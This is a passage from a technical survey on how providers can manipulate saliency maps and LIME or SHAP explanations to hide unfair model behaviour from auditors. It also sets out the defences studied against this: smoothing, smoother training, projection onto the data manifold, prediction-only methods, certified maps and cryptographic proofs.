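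Theoretical work suggests that a provider could mislead any explanation method. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that for any explanation method meeting certain natural conditions, there are datasets and classifiers for which the method can't distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. According to the survey, this limits what such methods can guarantee, but audits based on explanations may still be useful in practice.

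The question has become more pressing because, according to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, the EU's AI Act and its laws on digital services and markets increasingly require external assessments of high-risk systems. Reliable evidence for these assessments can be hard to get. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation. In other cases, companies delayed access to data they had promised researchers, or shared data with errors that undermined published work.

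## Defences and what each guarantees

The manipulations in the last two sections exploit different weaknesses: sharp bends in the model, and its unconstrained behaviour on inputs that never occur. A defence against one may do nothing about the other. A defence must also keep or improve the scores' faithfulness, because a method that returned the same map for every image would resist every manipulation without explaining anything about the model.

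### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the map on a copy of the network with every ReLU replaced by a softplus, while the original network still makes the predictions. Lowering the softplus parameter β lowers the curvature bound described earlier, so the gradient changes direction less between nearby inputs. Averaging over noise, as SmoothGrad does, has a similar effect, and they prove that the two methods are equivalent for a single ReLU.

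The slope of max(0, w·x) is w when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Averaging over noisy copies therefore gives w times the share of copies in which the unit is on. The slope of the softplus version is

w / (1 + exp(−β w·x)),

which is w times an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the noise follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve much like a Gaussian), the share of copies with the unit on follows exactly that curve. Noise with standard deviation σ corresponds to a β of about 1.7/(σ‖w‖), where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

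The function max(x1, x2) contains one such unit, with w = (1, −1). At (1.00, 0.99), the plain gradient is (1, 0). When Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to each input, the unit is on in about 53% of the noisy copies, so averaging their gradients gives the SmoothGrad scores of about (0.53, 0.47) given earlier. Replacing the unit with a softplus with β = 12 gives the same scores to two decimals, so the softplus scores also barely change between this input and (0.99, 1.00).

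The theorem doesn't extend to deeper networks, although the two kinds of map look alike in them. When Dombrowski and colleagues lowered β on their manipulated images, the original maps reappeared for all six methods, and a β of about 1 worked well. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful than attacks on the unsmoothed ones. The softplus version needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50.

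*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang et al., 2020) proves a bound for SmoothGrad on networks of any depth. If the network's output never exceeds F in size, the map changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance the input moves. For a probability and noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1, that limit is 200. Changing every value of an ImageNet photograph by 1/255 moves it a distance of about 1.5, so the bound allows the map to change by about 300. That is too loose to be useful here, because the gradient of a probability smoothed this much is never longer than about 4. The paper's experiments give better evidence that SmoothGrad helps. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of flower photographs, averaging over noise made maps harder to change than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients on most measures.

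#### What smoothing costs

Like any SmoothGrad map, a softplus map describes a smoother function than the deployed one. At (1.00, 0.99), the smoothed version of max(x1, x2) outputs 1.05 instead of 1.00 and depends on both inputs, although the real function depends only on x1 there. The smoothed gradient can still be a better guide to changes about as large as the noise. For example, raising x2 by 0.1 raises the real output by 0.09. The smoothed gradient predicts a rise of 0.05, while the plain gradient predicts no change. For much smaller changes, only the plain gradient is right.

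Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between the two functions' gradients the explanation gap. Because the smoother function is usually implicit, they estimate the gap by measuring how much a method changes the map's average spatial frequency, which is higher for grainier maps. On a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the average frequency was 0.390 (in arbitrary units) for the plain gradient and 0.286 for SmoothGrad, a gap of 0.104. On a pretrained ResNet50, the gap was 0.017.

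This estimate can miss large differences because it ignores where the bright pixels are. Shifting a whole map sideways, for example, would leave the gap at zero. A later experiment shows that the underlying concern is still justified. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet50 with softplus. The new network's maps hardly changed under attack, but its accuracy on Imagenette's ten classes fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Anyone who explains predictions with a softplus copy should therefore check that the copy still makes those predictions.

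Smoothing mainly protects against small changes to the input. It also removes a ripple added to the model, but not a constant slope, such as the one produced by the bank's altered weights or by a term 7x1 added to every logit. SmoothGrad gave misleading attributions for the altered text classifiers in the previous section almost as often as gradient times input did.

### Training a smoother model

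If the deployed model is itself smooth, its plain gradient can be stable and still describe the model that makes the predictions. In the 2025 experiment, Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained a network with softplus units from the start. Its plain gradient had an average frequency of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad's on the ReLU network.

Another approach, from Wang and colleagues, penalises the loss's curvature during training by adding an estimate of its largest value to the objective. A ReLU network's logits have no curvature within a linear piece, so the estimate uses only the logits' slopes and the predicted probabilities. It therefore omits the changes in slope where pieces meet, and it approaches zero as the predicted probability of one class approaches 1. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report more stable maps without a significant loss of accuracy. They also find that a change designed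 to alter one method's map is less likely to alter another's when the model is smoother.

Mehrpanah and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies on Imagenette. Sensitivity is the largest change in the gradient's direction found by a search over small image changes. It ranges from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal.

| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | Vision transformer accuracy | Vision transformer sensitivity |
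|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth units swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on the gradient's length | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The penalty made training about four times slower, while the higher learning rate barely slowed it. To see why the learning rate could matter, suppose the loss near a minimum is λw²/2 for a single weight w, where λ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so the steps grow if λ is greater than 2/η. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out minima with a curvature above 20. This is curvature with respect to the weights, but a first-layer unit computes w·x, so changing its weights can have much the same effect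 as changing its input. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a higher learning rate also lowers the expected curvature with respect to the input. One condition is a twice-differentiable loss, which ReLU networks lack.

These gains may partly reflect a weak starting point. The ordinary ResNet50 reached 77%, whereas Bhusal and Alam report 96.3% for an ordinarily trained network on the same ten classes. The benefit of a higher learning rate didn't extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights. Those maps often became less stable because attention concentrated on fewer positions.

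#### Why adversarial training makes maps sparse

Adversarial training usually lets an attacker change every input value by up to ε. If the loss has slopes g1, …, gd, the worst such change moves each value by ε in the direction of its slope's sign, and raises the loss by about

ε (|g1| + … + |gd|).

Training against these changes therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute slopes. This penalty favours a few strong features over many weak ones. Suppose x1 is always 1 or −1, x2 is always half of x1, and the model should output x1. The function 0.8x1 + 0.4x2 does this with the smallest possible sum of squared slopes, but its absolute slopes add up to 1.2. Using x1 alone reduces that sum to 1 and gives x2 a slope of zero.

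Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the number of neurons grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible error. Among such classifiers, it minimises the average sum of absolute slopes plus a measure of complexity. The proof assumes that training finds the best weights, and its objective matches adversarial training exactly only for certain losses. If the attack were limited by total Euclidean distance instead, the penalty would be the gradient's Euclidean length, which doesn't favour slopes of exactly zero.

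The sparse map is faithful to the adversarially trained model, but it is not a cleaner explanation of the ordinary model, because the two use different features. The adversarially trained model is also often less accurate. Bhusal and Alam found that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette. The table above shows no such loss, perhaps because its ordinary networks had more room to improve.

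With adversarial training, Bhusal and Alam's measure of instability relative to the logits rose from 2.33 to 2.55 for plain gradients on CIFAR-10. The measure divides the change in the saliency map by the change in the logits. Adversarial training is meant to keep the logits from changing, so the ratio can rise even if the maps change no more than before.

Their remedy is to blur the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. This lowered the measure from 13.12 to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10, and it reduced accuracy on Imagenette to 66.6%. In a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels, the score for plain gradients on Imagenette improved from 0.13 to 0.19, so those maps may have become more faithful as well as more stable.

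They also showed maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students, who rated their trust in the classification from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 with blurring. The ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on both datasets, so the clearer maps led people to trust the less accurate classifiers more.

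All of these remedies target small changes to the input. They work only if whoever trains the model wants stable explanations, so they don't protect against a provider who trains the model so that its explanations mislead.

### Projecting onto the data manifold

Anders and colleagues address altered models by removing the part of the gradient that points off the data manifold. In the bank example, the projection keeps the gender slope and replaces the slopes for income and taxes, a and b, with their part along the tax rule:

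(a + 0.4b)/1.16 × (1, 0.4).

If a and b are the second and third weights, a + 0.4b is 0.1 for both the honest weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the altered weights (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Both sets of weights therefore project to about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and gender is again the most important feature.

This works for any two models that agree on the whole manifold, because their slopes along it depend only on their outputs there. The guarantee is exact if the manifold is known exactly, but small errors in estimating the manifold can change the result a lot. If an auditor estimates the tax rate as 0.41 instead of 0.40, the honest weights still project to about (0.90, 0.09, 0.04), but the altered ones project to about (0.9, −8.5, −3.5), and gender's share of the total falls to 7%. The larger the slopes that the bank has hidden off the manifold, the more precisely the auditor has to know the manifold.

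For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues estimated the manifold around each image by fitting a flat surface through its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and used the directions in which its reconstructions could vary. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They describe ImageNet as a challenging and computationally demanding case that remains unsolved.

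Collecting more photographs is unlikely to solve the problem. On a d-dimensional manifold, halving the distance to the nearest neighbours takes about 2^d times as many images. Even at 26 dimensions, the lowest estimate for ImageNet given earlier, that is about 67 million times as many.

An attacker who knows about the projection can train a model to manipulate the projected maps directly. Anders and colleagues tried this on FashionMNIST and found the projected maps considerably harder to change than ordinary ones. The projection doesn't help if the manipulation changes the explained output on real inputs, as adding 7x1 to every logit does. It also doesn't fix saturation, so the two-valued gender feature described earlier, with a slope of zero at both values, would still score zero.

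Projected scores show more faithfully how the output responds to realistic changes, but they are a worse guide to which columns the model uses. Taxes, for example, get a score of 0.03 even though the honest model does not use them.

### Protecting LIME

More realistic copies of the input should make it harder to mislead LIME the way Slack and colleagues did. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) note in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* that several groups have worked on more robust sampling for LIME and SHAP since 2021.

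If every copy obeys the tax rule, the bank's honest and altered models give identical outputs on all of them, so the bank can't manipulate the explanation by switching between the two. But when features move together, as income and taxes do here, realistic copies don't determine how to divide the credit between them. Any slopes a for income and b for taxes with a + 0.4b = 0.1 fit equally well, including (0.1, 0) and (400.1, −1000). A mild penalty on large coefficients selects the smallest pair, about (0.09, 0.03), which is the projected gradient.

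#### Combining LIME and SHAP

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The aim was to combine LIME's resistance to inaccurate detectors with SHAP's more gradual failure as detectors improve. On COMPAS, the explanations' accuracy stayed above 80% until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

The test was lenient because the detectors were trained to recognise either LIME's or SHAP's copies, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had built one aimed at SHLIME itself. Multiplication also seems a poor way to combine the scores. If a model reduces LIME's score for race to zero, as in the earlier COMPAS example, the product is zero whatever SHAP's score is. Two negative scores give a positive product, so the sign no longer shows the direction of the effect. SHLIME is at best harder to manipulate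 with existing detectors, and nothing suggests it is more faithful.

#### Using only real predictions

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their method takes a set of real inputs and the predictions that the model has already made for them, and works as follows:

1. Give each feature j its own function fj, and estimate the prediction from the sum of the fj(xj) plus a constant. For a classifier, a sigmoid turns the sum into a probability.
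2. Hide a random selection of features at each training step, so that the sum has to give a reasonable estimate from whichever features remain.
3. Report fj(xj) as the score of feature j. It shows how much learning that feature's value should change one's guess about the prediction.

They tested Rule of Thumb on models like those Slack and colleagues built, using data on credit and criminal justice. In ten experiments, it ranked the hidden sensitive feature first at least 89% of the time, and in six of them it did so every time. LIME and SHAP did so no more than 5% of the time, with one exception. Rule of Thumb never runs the model on artificial inputs, so it is unaffected by the harmless classifier that misleads LIME, or by any other change that affects only inputs that never occur.

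Rule of Thumb is also fast on language models after the first explanation. LIME needs 5,000 additional model runs per explanation by default, and SHAP needs 500. For a model that predicts the outcomes of Indian court appeals, the first Rule of Thumb explanation took 1,160 seconds on a computer without a graphics processor, and each later one took less than 0.1 milliseconds. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation.

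The scores measure how well a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. In the earlier income example, the unused euro column could score as high as the dollar column that the model uses. Rawal and colleagues also apply the method to features that the model never receives. This can help detect discrimination through a proxy, but it can't show which column caused the discrimination.

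The method also misses some features that the model uses. If x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, neither alone helps predict x1 × x2, so both should score zero. Because fj depends only on feature j, everyone with the same income gets the same score for income. Rule of Thumb is therefore closer to a statistical summary of the model's decisions than to a local explanation, which suits an auditor who has records of real decisions and little reason to trust the provider.

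### Certified maps

Most of these defences have only been tested against particular attacks. Anani and colleagues instead prove that parts of a map can't change under any sufficiently small change to the image. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

1. Make many noisy copies of the image and compute a map for each.
2. In each map, label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
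3. Certify a pixel's label if it occurs in more than a share τ of the copies, and otherwise leave the pixel uncertified.

The majority label of a certified pixel then stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹(τ) is the number of standard deviations below which a share τ of a Gaussian lies. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If a label occurs in a share Φ(t) of the copies, this can lower its share to Φ(t − r/σ) at most, so the label keeps its majority as long as r is less than σt. Because the shares come from a finite sample, the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence and not with certainty.

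The radius R is small for large images. For example, with σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 and pixel values from 0 to 1, R is about 0.17. That covers a change of 43 steps out of 255 to a single colour value, but only about a tenth of a step per value if the change is spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues allowed up to 8 steps per value, which can move the image a distance of about 12. Guaranteeing a radius that large at the same τ would take noise with a standard deviation of 18, many times the full range of a pixel value.

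Anani and colleagues certified 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. They found the best balance in LRP and in RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the output. They also tested whether the certified pixels lay in the right part of an image grid and whether deleting them lowered the model's confidence. These tests are needed because a certificate guarantees only stability.

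### Proof that the provider followed the procedure

A bank customer who receives an explanation usually can't tell whether the bank computed it from the model that made the decision. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) solves this with cryptography while keeping the model secret. The bank first sets LIME's settings and publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each decision, it then sends the customer the prediction, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the explanation follows from the committed model and reveals nothing else about the weights.

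The bank might still redraw the random copies until it liked the result. To prevent this, a hash function generates the copies from two random numbers, one that the bank committed to earlier and one that the customer supplies. The proof checks only that the bank's solution to LIME's regression is optimal, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole regression.

For small neural networks and standard LIME, the bank needed at most 1.5 minutes to generate a proof on a server with 64 processors. The proof was 13 kilobytes, and the customer could verify it in 0.12 seconds. The tests used fully connected networks on three standard datasets, so the times don't show that the method is practical for large image or language models.

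ExpProof rules out using one model for decisions and another for explanations, changing the model for particular customers, and choosing LIME's settings after seeing the result. It can't make LIME itself more faithful. A bank could commit to a model like the one Slack and colleagues built and run LIME on it exactly as promised, and every customer would receive a misleading explanation with a valid proof.
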